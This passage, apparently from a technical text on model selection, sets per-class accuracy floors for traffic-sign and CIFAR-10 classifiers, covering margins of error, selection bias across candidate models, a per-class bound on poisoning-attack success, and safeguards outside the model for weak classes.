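The current model falls below the floor for stop signs. Both candidates meet every floor, but candidate 2 loses 12 points of average accuracy, so the owner should choose candidate 1. Candidate 1's weakest class is speed limit signs, at 50%, which is acceptable because those errors are less serious. Choosing by worst-class score alone would have favored the current model, whose lowest score is 58%.

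Each score should exceed its floor by more than the margin of error. With 1,000 test images of stop signs, candidate 1's score of 74% has a margin of ±2.7 points and passes. With 100 images, the margin is ±8.6 points, and the owner would need more images before accepting the model. Trying many candidate models makes it easier for a bad one to pass by luck, so the owner should choose a candidate using one set of images and apply the rule using another. Checking many classes doesn't add to this risk, because every class has to pass.

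By the same reasoning, the success rate of a poisoning attack on class $k$, averaged over several retrained models, should be at most $B/c_k$ at a stated poison budget.

Errors on a class may be harmful enough that it needs more robustness than current training methods can provide. None of the CIFAR-10 networks in these comparisons had more than 39.3% robust accuracy on its weakest class at 8/255, so none would meet a requirement of 50% for every class. The owner then has to limit the damage with safeguards outside the model, such as requiring a second sensor or a person to confirm decisions that involve the weak class.
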